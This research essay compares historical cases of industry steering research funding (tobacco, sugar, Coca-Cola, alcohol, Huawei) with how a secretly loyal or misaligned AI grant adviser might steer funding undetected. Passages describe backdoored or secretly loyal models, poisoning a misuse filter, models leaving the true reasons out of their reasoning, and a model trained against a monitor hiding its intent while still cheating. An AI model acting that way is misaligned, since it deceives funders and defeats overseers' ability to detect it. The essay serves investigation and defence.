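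Other researchers have demonstrated parts of a larger attack. The summary cites work showing that attackers can plant harmful data on the web at modest cost, and that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In another experiment, 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a filter meant to catch misuse. A foundation that used a second model to check the first would therefore need to find out who trained the second. Nobody has publicly shown all these parts working together in a leading commercial model.

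Insiders at an AI company would find it easiest to make a model steer research money. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, because they could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without any other human knowing. Such a leader would probably have bigger ambitions than grant-making, but a model trained to serve its principal everywhere would also do so when a foundation asked it to read proposals, even if the principal had never thought about research funding. A foreign government might have more direct reasons to influence funding. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain considerable leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. The state could use that leverage to influence American research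 priorities.

Kwon and colleagues point out that a secretly loyal AI has a human beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for. An investigator could compare the model's scores on matched pairs of proposals that differ only in whether the results might hurt the suspected beneficiary. The people who planted the loyalty might also have written emails, argued with colleagues or fired someone who objected. Leaks and lawsuits exposed tobacco executives through similar evidence. A misaligned AI acting on its own has no such beneficiary and might leave no comparable evidence outside its logs.

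### Reasons to doubt it

Financial records are a much greater obstacle for an AI that holds money than for one that advises a foundation. An AI that holds money has to get past the account's owner, a payment company, a bank and the charity that receives the gift. If the AI only advises, the records lead to the foundation, which really did make the grant and may sincerely believe that it chose freely. The useful evidence is the instructions staff gave the model, the summaries it wrote and the proposals it left out. A foundation might not keep these, and they might contain only reasonable-sounding comments about feasibility.

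An AI that could do research itself might still want to influence human scientists, because they control many of the laboratories and patients that some research requires, and governments may take their conclusions more seriously. It might also want to stop people from asking a question. An AI can't prevent humans from studying concealment by doing its own research, but it might persuade a funder that the subject was unpromising. If it wanted something like better batteries, it might do better to work on them itself than to persuade a committee to fund them, and might not need to influence human scientists at all. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that AI already automates scientific work in national laboratories. As AI does more of the research, computing time may become the resource worth steering, and an AI that helps allocate it would be in the same position as one that advises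 on grants.

Rival funders might also make up the difference if an AI influences a single foundation, but not if they use the same model. When one foundation neglects a good question, scientists can apply to another, and a funder looking for neglected work may see an opportunity. Suppose ten foundations with equal budgets each spend 20% of their money on a question, and a model's advice halves that share wherever staff use it. If one foundation uses the model, the question's share of all the money falls to 19%. If seven do, it falls to 13%, and the other three would have to notice the shortfall and each spend about 43% of their budgets on the question to restore the total.

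A preference learned in training would be present in every copy of a model, so the copies could produce this effect without a message board. Investigators could read all the agents' communications and find no conspiracy. The OpenAI agents were easier to catch because they had to find each other and agree on a plan.

The adviser route is therefore the most plausible of the four. The AI needs no money, company or accomplice, and the funder gives it access. However, staff can overrule its advice, and nobody has found a model with a stable hidden preference about what science should study. A secretly loyal model could have such a preference, but this would require someone with access to its training who can keep the secret. A developer's own funding programme would give its model similar influence, but over less money, and people already have reason to suspect the source. An AI with its own bank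 account is the least plausible route, because it would have to hide its payments as well as its preference.

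## Tobacco and sugar company archives

A company that wanted to steer research needed executives, lawyers and scientists to work together, and they wrote to one another. Their letters are the best evidence of deliberate steering, but most stayed hidden for decades. An AI that advised a foundation would need to persuade fewer people and might leave no letters.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

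By 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American cigarette companies responded in 1954 by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them it would be better to fund science and use it to create doubt than to avoid it. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

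A board of reputable scientists reviewed the Council's ordinary grants, which made it look like any other research charity. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, already believed that heredity was a major cause of cancer. The companies didn't need to change his mind, which fits Holman and Bruner's idea of industrial selection. Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, admitted that larger budgets for the Council were hard to justify. But he called the Council the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*.

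The Council also ran "special projects", which the scientific board never screened. The general counsels of six tobacco companies directed these projects, with help from outside law firms. Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the US government's case against the industry, that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* reproduces her findings on how the projects worked. The lawyers mainly wanted friendly witnesses for trials and congressional hearings. Companies could see papers before the scientists submitted them to journals, and had some say in what was published. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, then quoted some of these scientists as if they were independent.

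From 1966 to October 1990, the companies paid $18.27 million into the special projects fund, or about $740,000 a year. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds supplied 65% of the money. One researcher's firm, Theodor D Sterling Limited, had received $2.5 million for six projects by March 1988. SourceWatch reports that Sterling also received money for these projects from public bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control.

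Lawyers paid other scientists through separate accounts. A list of recipients from one of these, Special Account No. 4, has more than 200 entries, but it names fewer scientists than that because it includes companies, universities and some repeated names. Appearing on the list doesn't prove that someone did dishonest research.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies also funded, divided its work in a similar way. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the centre's projects outside peer review focused on secondhand smoke, and that the industry used them in court. None of its much larger body of peer-reviewed research had that focus. It covered questions such as whether carpets give off harmful gases and whether office plants improve the air. Anyone who saw only the peer-reviewed grants would have found a respectable programme that neglected secondhand smoke.

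Some researchers defended the Council. Carl Seltzer, whose visit to Australia and New Zealand had pleased the industry's lawyers, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that it supported all kinds of research, including work "contrary to the interests of the tobacco companies". He may have been right about the ordinary grants, since a few unwelcome findings would have helped the Council look independent. But *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects and that the industry used the results to deflect attention from the dangers of tobacco.

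### How the tobacco files came out

American courts usually protect confidential communication between lawyers and their clients. The tobacco companies put lawyers in charge of research, which let them claim this protection for scientific records. Legg and colleagues found related tactics, including storing scientific documents where opponents in lawsuits couldn't obtain them.

The privilege began to fail in 1992, in Susan Haines's lawsuit against the Liggett Group and other companies. Judge H. Lee Sarokin ruled that the privilege didn't cover certain special-projects documents, because the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. An appeals court set aside his order and removed him from the case, but his opinion had already quoted from the documents.

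The whistleblower Merrell Williams then revealed far more. As a paralegal working on Brown & Williamson's files, he had secretly copied thousands of pages. In 1994, copies reached Congress, newspapers and Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. *Lawyer control* drew on documents from an anonymous source and from Congress, along with the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer.

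In 1998, the companies settled with US states that had sued them over the cost of treating smokers. The settlements required the companies to open their files. WHO counts six million documents, totalling more than 35 million pages, from seven manufacturers and two affiliated organisations. The settlements also closed the Council, but Philip Morris International began funding a new research foundation in 2017.

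Even this enormous archive is incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler found the companies had "destroyed documents". Philip Morris kept deleting emails more than 60 days old for at least two years after the court ordered it to preserve evidence. The Department of Justice case history records that in 2004 her court partly granted a request to punish the company for failing to preserve evidence. She held eleven executives and officers responsible.

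### Proving intent

Statistics can show that sponsored studies differ from other studies without showing why. Bero described a comparison of reviews on secondhand smoke in which reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that it was harmless. The companies might have pressured the reviewers, or picked people who already believed it was harmless.

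The lawyers' letters are much harder to explain innocently. In January 1966, the lawyer John Russell told the president of Lorillard that lawyers and Council staff were working toward "some sort of a master plan" for the industry's research. He divided the research into three categories: "adversary needs" (such as lawsuits and congressional hearings), "defensive needs" and basic research. Someone trying to find out what causes lung cancer would not need the first two categories.

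The lawyers knew such letters were dangerous. Notes from a January 1978 meeting include advice to discuss Special Account No. 4 by phone and never to put the details in writing. A month later, William Shinn of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote a letter recommending more special projects and reminding company lawyers not to keep notes on developing witnesses.

### Sugar and tooth decay

The sugar industry set up a research body, the Sugar Research Foundation, in 1943. When the tobacco companies founded their committee eleven years later, they hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

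In 1966, the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. Its scientists had evidence that sucrose (table sugar) was especially harmful because it helped bacteria stick to teeth. The industry didn't deny that sugar damaged teeth. The foundation's 1950 annual report had already given its aim as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

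*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses industry documents to reconstruct how the sugar industry pursued that aim. In 1967, the foundation joined chocolate and confectionery companies in funding Bertram Cohen, a British scientist who was using monkeys to develop a tooth-decay vaccine and an enzyme to break up plaque. The foundation contributed only $12,000 over about three years to a project that cost $120,000 a year. A newspaper article about the monkeys mentioned that a charity, the Nuffield Foundation, had paid for their building, but not that the industry had contributed money.

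The foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation in 1968 and chose Philip Ross, a former official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as its president. It moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the NIH. In October 1969, Ross convened a panel on tooth decay. The panel included eight of the nine members of the government committee setting priorities for the new programme. The only committee member not on the panel was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped single out sucrose.

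Later that year, the sugar foundation sent the government task force a report on dental research. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the call for proposals that the dental institute issued in 1971. They found that the institute had copied or closely paraphrased 78% of the report. This material made up 110 of the 274 lines (40%) in which the institute described its priorities.

The call left out a standard test for ranking foods by how much tooth decay they cause. Government advisers had discussed such a test at a workshop in March 1970, and none had argued against developing one. The industry's panel had also recommended studying the question, but the sugar foundation left it off its final list of major approaches. A reliable test could have supported warning labels or limits on advertising sweets to children.

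The institute received 112 proposals and funded 17. Basil Bibby, a member of the priorities committee who had wanted research on foods, recalled in 1990 that the programme had given "one or two small research grants" on the subject, compared with hundreds of generous awards for other work. He wrote that because the institute was the main source of money for dental research, no American group could afford to study the subject properly. This is unusually direct testimony that a funding decision left a question unstudied, although Bibby had a stake in the neglected work.

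It's harder to say how much the sugar industry influenced the institute's priorities. A month before the industry's panel met, Richard Greulich, a senior scientist at the institute, told a sugar industry audience that cutting out sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". The institute's committee had also agreed on most of its priorities before it received the industry's report. The panel and the committee had eight members in common, so ideas could have travelled in either direction. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the institute considered sugar restriction impractical, that they relied on one collection of industry papers and that they couldn't interview the main participants.

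The sugar foundation took credit in a February 1970 report to its scientific advisers, which described how closely Ross had worked with the chairman of the government task force. The report would be weak evidence on its own, because trade associations have reason to exaggerate their influence to their supporters. The matching text is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. Together they establish that the industry tried to shape the programme and that its wording got into the call.

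### The dispute over sugar and heart disease

The better-known sugar case is weaker evidence of agenda steering. In 1965, the Sugar Research Foundation commissioned Project 226, a review of research on diet and heart disease by Harvard nutrition scientists. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's funding. The review attributed heart disease to fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar.

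Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, found letters about the project in boxes in the basement of a Harvard library, according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz reported that the foundation had paid $6,500 for the review, set its objective, supplied articles for it and seen drafts.

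The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that this story gets the order of events wrong. Mark Hegsted and his Harvard colleagues had just finished a dairy-funded study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry disliked the result. The sugar industry heard about it and paid the scientists to elaborate on views they already held. CUNY SPH's summary of the argument, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), says that food companies routinely funded nutrition research at the time, journals didn't require authors to disclose such funding, and the American Heart Association had already embraced low-fat diets.

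Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that they had never concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy. They objected that it judged evidence against sugar more harshly than evidence against fat, which they considered bad practice in any decade. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that members of Kearns's group had told journalists that the review helped derail discussion of sugar for decades, and that nobody had shown that the review would have been different without the money.

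The historians are right about that last point, and it is the biggest gap in the case. But their account doesn't clear the sugar industry of steering, because finding scientists with convenient views and paying them to write more is still industrial selection. The letters show what the foundation wanted from the review, but not what nutrition scientists would otherwise have believed, particularly when so many already blamed fat.

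*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) examines animal research that the sugar foundation funded. Early data strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of blood fat linked to heart disease. The foundation ended the funding and didn't disclose the data. Funders end grants for many reasons, but this resembles how the drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found dangerous side effects.

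### Decades of delay

The table measures the time from each act to the first major disclosure of the documents behind it.

| Act | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies found their research committee, 1954 | Court opinion quotes internal documents, 1992 | 38 years |
| Companies begin paying into the special projects fund, 1966 | The same opinion, 1992 | 26 years |
| Sugar foundation commissions the heart disease review, 1965 | Academic paper, 2016 | 51 years |
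| Sugar foundation submits its dental report, 1969 | Academic paper, 2015 | 46 years |

The tobacco files became generally available six years after the court opinion and 44 years after the committee was founded. These figures probably understate the usual delay because they exclude any undiscovered schemes.

The dental case came to light partly by luck. Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the sugar foundation, kept his correspondence, and the University of Illinois preserved it after he died in 1971. Kearns found the collection in 2010 with a Google search for the foundation's name and the word "archives". It contained 1,551 relevant pages, compared with more than 35 million in the tobacco files. Kearns needed no court order to see them, but by then the programme they described was almost 40 years old.

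### What would replace the memo

Executives write memos because they need other people to approve a budget or carry out a plan. An AI that marked down proposals on one subject would need nobody's approval, so investigators would have to rely on the records the software produces in ordinary use. These include prompts (the instructions and documents staff give the model), outputs such as summaries and scores, and tool logs, which record actions like opening a file or sending an email. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

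These records may be in several places. The foundation has the prompts and outputs if it saves them, and the AI company may have copies on its servers. The AI company may be the only one with the model's full reasoning. OpenAI, for example, has shown users only a summary. If the model works through another company's software, that company may have the tool logs.

Most of these records don't last long by default. In 2025, OpenAI's general policy was to erase chats within 30 days after a user deleted them. For customers who connected their own software to its models, it kept most data for up to 30 days, and some of those customers could arrange for it to keep none. The shortest delay in the table is more than 300 times that 30-day limit. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs from systems it classes as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include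 assessing research grants.

Courts can make AI companies keep records for longer. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the outputs as evidence. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified users, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

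AI logs can become evidence on a scale comparable to the tobacco files, and much faster. But the publishers had an obvious complaint and sued while OpenAI still had records. A scientist whose proposal narrowly missed a shortlist would have little reason to suspect the model, so they would probably never sue. OpenAI also said that the preservation order didn't cover its ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and a large foundation might well be one of them. Without a lawsuit, outsiders depend on the company's cooperation, as METR had to when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

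### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning, which looks like the closest thing to a tobacco lawyer's letter, may leave out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

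A grant adviser might likewise reject a proposal because of its subject but write only about feasibility. Written reasoning that shows no bias would therefore be weak evidence that the adviser is unbiased. The experiment used models from early 2025 and simple questions, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to grant reviews. The models also had no particular reason to conceal the hints.

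Incriminating reasoning is more useful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often stated its plan to do so in its reasoning. A second model caught 95% of one set of cheating attempts when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and final answers. When the researchers trained a model to avoid writing such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The tobacco lawyers' advice about taking notes similarly removed evidence of the plan without changing the plan itself.

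An AI that starts each task with no memory of the last can pursue a long plan only if it leaves notes for itself or has a preference so stable that it doesn't need them. It may therefore need to write more than its developers expect. Investigators could find such notes, but if the AI relies on a stable preference, even a complete set of logs might contain only individually reasonable judgments.

Investigators could also rerun an AI on matched pairs of proposals, which they can't do with a committee from 1969. That would test how the model behaves without relying on its explanation, although it wouldn't show whether anyone had planted any preference they found. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers that determine how they behave) for at least as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. To use them, an investigator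 would also need the original prompts and proposals, the settings and the exact version of the model. A foundation could keep all of that for decades at very little cost, but it would have to start before anyone suspected a problem.

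## Leaks and inquiries into Coca-Cola, alcohol and Huawei money

Journalists and campaigners exposed three later schemes within five years of their start, much sooner than the tobacco and sugar schemes came to light. In each one, an organization with a scientific reputation acted as an intermediary between a company and the researchers.

| Company | Intermediary and money | First public clue | Proof | Outcome |
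|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Global Energy Balance Network; $1.5 million, 2014 | Newspaper report on the network's funding, August 2015 | Emails and an internal proposal, 2015–16 | Network disbands |
| Five alcohol producers | The charitable foundation of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH); about two thirds of a $100 million trial, planned from 2013 | Newspaper report on the trial's funding, July 2017 | Emails, March to June 2018 | NIH ends the trial, June 2018 |
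| Huawei | Optica Foundation; $1.5 million a year, promised in December 2021 | Bloomberg report, May 2024 | Confidential contract, 2024 | Optica agrees to return the money, June 2024; its chief executive leaves, August 2024 |

### Coca-Cola's "honest broker"

The Global Energy Balance Network was a group of scientists who argued that people should fight obesity by balancing the calories they eat against the calories they burn. The physiology is sound, but the message suited Coca-Cola because it allows for a high-calorie diet if a person exercises enough.

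In March 2014, Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, told two of the network's academics, Steven Blair and James Hill, that the company needed "to be hands-off" as the network got going. That July, she emailed a proposal for the network to a small group of academics. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018) analysed the proposal in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community*. The proposal is as frank as the tobacco lawyers' letters. Coca-Cola's staff described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" and called the science of energy balance a "weapon" in that war. They wanted the public to regard the network as an "honest broker".

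Much of the proposal concerned publicity, but some concerned research. The network would be "a conduit" between funders and scientists with new ideas, making it a funding intermediary as well as the recipient of Coca-Cola's money. It would also nominate its scholars for "key government panels". It would "play offence with alternative solutions" rather than directly attack proposals to tax or ban unhealthy food. The proposal amounts to a sponsor's written plan for what Legg and colleagues call "safe" research.

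In August 2015, The New York Times reported on Coca-Cola's role in the network. The network's website hadn't mentioned Coca-Cola's money until Yoni Freedhoff, an obesity specialist in Ottawa, wrote to ask who funded it. Coca-Cola had also registered the site's web address. The network disbanded after the press coverage.

### How the emails came out

A freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask a public body for its records. Coca-Cola isn't a public body, but several of the scientists it funded worked at state universities, so anyone could request their emails. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) describes how US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, did this in 2015 and 2016. It asked universities in Colorado, Louisiana, South Carolina and West Virginia for staff correspondence with the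 company. The universities released 36,931 pages, which two people sorted by hand. The proposal for the network also came from a state records request.

Only seven of the documents mentioned Coca-Cola's sponsorship of the congress, a conference on exercise and health. In one, a 2012 memo, company staff prepared a public statement that Coca-Cola had "no involvement in the deliberations about the agenda, topic areas and speakers". But Applebaum had been suggesting topics to scientists the company funded. For example, she encouraged Blair to submit an abstract on energy balance, and he spoke on that subject in a session Coca-Cola sponsored.

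The emails prove the statement was misleading. They are weaker evidence that Applebaum changed what anyone studied, since Blair was an exercise scientist and might have chosen the same topic without her.

Requests to federal agencies can be much less productive. For *Public Meets Private* (2019), Maani Hessari, Ruskin and colleagues sent ten requests to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asking for its staff's correspondence with Coca-Cola and a research institute that the company helped fund. Only three produced any documents, 295 pages in all. The CDC initially rejected three requests as too broad, although all ten were similar in scope. Three were still pending about two years later. The agency also withheld 102 pages to protect confidential commercial information.

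Louisiana State University released emails between Applebaum and a CDC official, Michael Pratt, that the CDC had not provided. The sender and every recipient of an email usually have a copy, so a company that wants to keep it secret has to rely on all of them not to release it.

Gary Ruskin of US Right to Know co-wrote all three papers, and his group has an obvious interest in finding misconduct. But Maani Hessari and colleagues published every email they received from the CDC, so readers can check their interpretation. The more serious limit is that emails can show what Coca-Cola wanted, but an investigator would need publication data to tell whether exercise research displaced research on sugary drinks.

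### The alcohol trial

Older studies found that light drinkers had less heart disease than people who didn't drink. But many of these studies counted former drinkers as abstainers, and people who give up alcohol are sometimes already ill. Studies that correct for this find a smaller benefit or none. A trial that randomly assigned people to have one drink a day or none could help settle the question.

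In 2013, two established researchers approached Diageo, one of the world's largest spirits companies, about paying for a trial of moderate drinking and cardiovascular health. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) uses emails to reconstruct what followed. Officials at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of the NIH that supported the trial, helped the researchers persuade the industry to fund it. Diageo, Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Heineken and Pernod Ricard eventually agreed to contribute. MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question* puts the institute's share at $20 million and the companies' at $67.7 million.

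The companies' money went through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that can accept private donations for the agency's work. Executives wanted the institute to have a central role because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings, so the intermediary was useful to the companies mainly for its reputation.

Government scientists told executives that the trial could provide the "level of evidence necessary" to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet, according to The BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (2018). In another email, sent before the trial had enrolled anyone, one of the researchers wrote that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

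The executives also asked detailed questions about the design. They discussed whether breast cancer would be one of the outcomes, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate bad results. One suggested a narrower age range. The officials thought the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without the industry's money, so they had a strong reason to keep the companies happy.

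The first leak came early, when someone in the wine industry revealed that the NIH was seeking money from alcohol companies. It had little effect, though officials at the institute discussed how to manage the disclosure. Apart from one trade association, wine producers had no part in the talks, mostly because they were too small to be likely donors, and people left out of a deal may have less reason to keep it quiet.

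*Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* recounts that the public learned about the companies' funding from a New York Times report in July 2017. The trial still started enrolling people on 5 February 2018. On 17 March, the newspaper revealed that the researchers and officials had courted the companies. Its second report drew on emails and travel vouchers obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and on interviews with former federal officials.

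Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, called for an investigation within days. The trial stopped enrolling on 10 May, with 105 of a planned 7,800 participants, according to DAIC (2018). In June, a working group of the NIH director's advisory committee recommended ending it, and the NIH agreed. The trial had continued for eight months after the news of who was paying for it, but the emails showing how the institute had obtained the money ended it in three months.

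### Missing the harms

The trial's main outcome combined several kinds of heart and circulatory disease, a common way to get enough cases for a clear answer. But it left out heart failure, which heavy drinking can cause. If alcohol prevented some heart attacks and caused some heart failure, the main result would include only the benefit.

Outside reviewers commissioned by the NIH also concluded that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the 7,800 participants were women, divided equally between drinking and abstaining, and three in every 1,000 women would normally develop breast cancer each year. Over six years, each group of 1,950 women would have about 35 cases. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, the drinkers would have only three or four extra cases, a difference that chance could easily produce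 or hide. The companies could then have advertised a benefit for the heart from a trial that had found no clear evidence of a higher cancer risk.

An honest researcher might have designed the same trial, because measuring cancer properly would have taken more people, time and money. The design flaws look much more suspicious alongside emails in which officials and researchers reassured the companies about the likely results. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced the biased design together. They describe companies influencing the trial through bargaining, without needing to dictate the protocol.

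The researchers stood by the scientific integrity of their decisions. A spokeswoman for Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where lead investigator Kenneth Mukamal worked, told Healio (2018) that he was an experienced scientist who had led dozens of important studies, and that the hospital took the findings very seriously. Ending the trial also meant losing a chance to learn whether light drinking protects the heart, which nobody knows for certain. But PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) reports that the working group doubted the results would have been "actionable or believable".

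### A decline with two explanations

The trial is mainly a case of results bias. The working group also found a possible sign of agenda steering in the institute's whole set of research grants, where funding had fallen over time for some kinds of research highly relevant to alcohol policy. The group concluded that it was "not unusual" for an institute's portfolio to evolve.

The finding settles little, because funding for a topic can fall when scientists lose interest in it, when better proposals arrive on other subjects, or when an official wants to please the industry. Comparing one year's grants with another's can't distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the group's conclusion needs further investigation, given what the group had discovered about the same institute's decisions.

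Individual emails are more informative than the overall decline. *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2023) describes one in which a director of the institute appeared to assure an industry executive that it would fund no more research by David Jernigan and his colleagues on alcohol marketing. In another, a staff member complained that an executive from a spirits trade association had "hit on me again" about a grant to study how privatising alcohol sales affects drinking.

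These emails identify particular questions that worried the industry, so an investigator could start by checking whether Jernigan applied again, how reviewers scored his proposals and who made the final decision. If an AI adviser had caused the same decline, the portfolio would look identical, but there might be no executive asking for favours and no official granting them.

Mitchell and McCambridge made a further request for every email between three senior officials at the institute and 24 industry addresses, including those of Diageo and the Beer Institute. They received 4,784 pages covering 2013 to early 2021. Excluding material about the trial, 43 members of the institute's staff appeared in exchanges with 15 industry bodies or in internal discussions about them. In 2013, officials discussed with industry representatives who should be the institute's next director.

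Even this much correspondence didn't settle whether the institute had changed its research priorities for the industry. Mitchell and McCambridge write that it is still urgent to find out how far commercial interests have shaped alcohol research agendas. The emails show that the industry had access to the people who made funding decisions. To measure the effect of that access, someone would also have to examine the proposals that the institute rejected and those that scientists were too discouraged to submit.

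### Huawei's anonymous prize

Optica is a professional society, based in Washington, for scientists who study light. On 23 December 2021, its charitable arm, the Optica Foundation, signed a contract with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US trade restrictions. Huawei agreed to pay $1.5 million a year for ten years, and the foundation used the money to launch a research competition. In both 2022 and 2023, the foundation gave ten early-career scientists $100,000 each.

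*Blacklisted Chinese tech giant is covertly funding scientific research at U.S. universities* (O'Keeffe, 2024) revealed on 2 May 2024 that Huawei was the competition's only funder, citing people familiar with the arrangement and nonpublic documents. One document stated that the foundation "shall not be required to designate Huawei as the funding source" and made the relationship itself confidential.

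Applicants, university officials and one of the judges told O'Keeffe that they hadn't known the money came from Huawei. Harvard, which has a policy against working with Huawei, was among the universities that had accepted prize money for a winner. Kevin Gamache, who runs research security at Texas A&M University, found that two of its scientists had applied without knowing the source. He said the university's checks would have caught any link to Huawei that wasn't "heavily obfuscated like this".

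Huawei had several ways to influence the competition. One of its executives, Xiang Liu, sat on the ten-person selection committee. Under the contract, the foundation was also to invite Huawei's experts to help with the call for proposals and the review of awards. The foundation's listed subjects of interest included undersea and space-based communications, which are close to Huawei's business.

The evidence that Huawei steered research is still weak. The American Institute of Physics describes a competition that also covered health and the environment. Nobody has shown that Huawei wrote the list of subjects or that Liu influenced the other nine judges. Coca-Cola and the alcohol producers wanted to protect their products from bad news, whereas Huawei may have wanted useful research, contact with talented scientists or goodwill.

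Huawei told O'Keeffe it had kept its name private so the competition wouldn't look like advertising, and that it meant no harm. Elizabeth Rogan, Optica's chief executive, said American donors sometimes asked for anonymity too. She also said that outside lawyers had reviewed the donation and the foundation's board had approved it. An export-control lawyer thought the arrangement was probably legal because the competition supported research intended for publication.

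Both organisations later denied any secrecy. In Times Higher Education's *US lawmakers challenge 'secrecy' on Huawei-funded research grant* (2024), Rogan pointed out that Optica had acknowledged Huawei as a donor in its magazine and annual report and on its website. A Huawei spokesperson called the suggestion of secrecy "absurd".

This defence is accurate but incomplete. The 2023 annual report did list Huawei among donors who had given more than $1 million since the foundation began, but it didn't say when Huawei had given the money or what it was for. The foundation's website named the contributors to all of its 11 prizes and fellowships for early-career scientists except this one. Applicants therefore couldn't have learned who was paying for the prize from anything Optica published.

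### What Congress added

Two weeks after the first report, the Republican chairman and the leading Democrat of the House Science Committee (2024) wrote to Rogan. They accused Optica of compromising universities' ability to comply with laws on disclosing foreign support and asked for the contract. Optica told the committee on 6 June that it would return all of Huawei's money for the competition. Bloomberg's *Optica cuts ties with Huawei after secret funding exposed* (2024) reports that Rogan told her board that the funding had "diverted attention from the program's mission". About two weeks earlier, she had said she expected the programme to continue.

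Optica sent the committee the contract but did not say whether the winners had known the source of their money. In a second letter in July, the House Science Committee (2024) complained about this and pointed out that the contract set aside $1.35 million a year for awards, while the prizes came to only $1 million. Finding this gap required both the contract and the prize amounts published on Optica's website.

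The letter also cited another Bloomberg report that Huawei had recommended people for the selection committee, a role Optica hadn't mentioned. Bloomberg had also found a budget for up to five winners to present their work at a Huawei-backed conference in China. Optica's board then reviewed the competition. Rogan and the foundation's executive director, Chad Stark, both stepped down, according to Electro Optics' *Optica CEO steps down amid Huawei funding inquiry*.

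A records request would probably not have exposed this scheme, because Optica is a private organisation and the public universities whose scientists applied had only documents naming Optica. Somebody with access had to show a reporter the contract. An insider can reveal documents that records laws don't cover, but may also be mistaken, hold a grudge or choose documents selectively. The contract mattered because other people could check it, and Congress obtained its own copy.

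### Who would know about an AI

Each scheme left evidence outside the company, and many people could have revealed what they knew. Coca-Cola's emails were on state university servers, the alcohol executives' emails were in a federal agency's files, and Huawei's contract was with a society that had its own board, staff and lawyers.

Nobody can reveal a secret that no human knows, and a leak becomes much more likely as more people learn it. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. It then has about an 86% chance of lasting five years if three people know it, and about an 8% chance if 50 do.

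Real people don't behave so independently, and they have to think something is wrong before they report it. Rogan said Optica had been completely open about its funding with both boards and the staff. If so, dozens of people may have known about Huawei's donation for more than two years without telling the scientists. They might have trusted the lawyers or seen nothing unusual in an anonymous gift.

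The table estimates who would know about each of the four ways an AI could direct research money.

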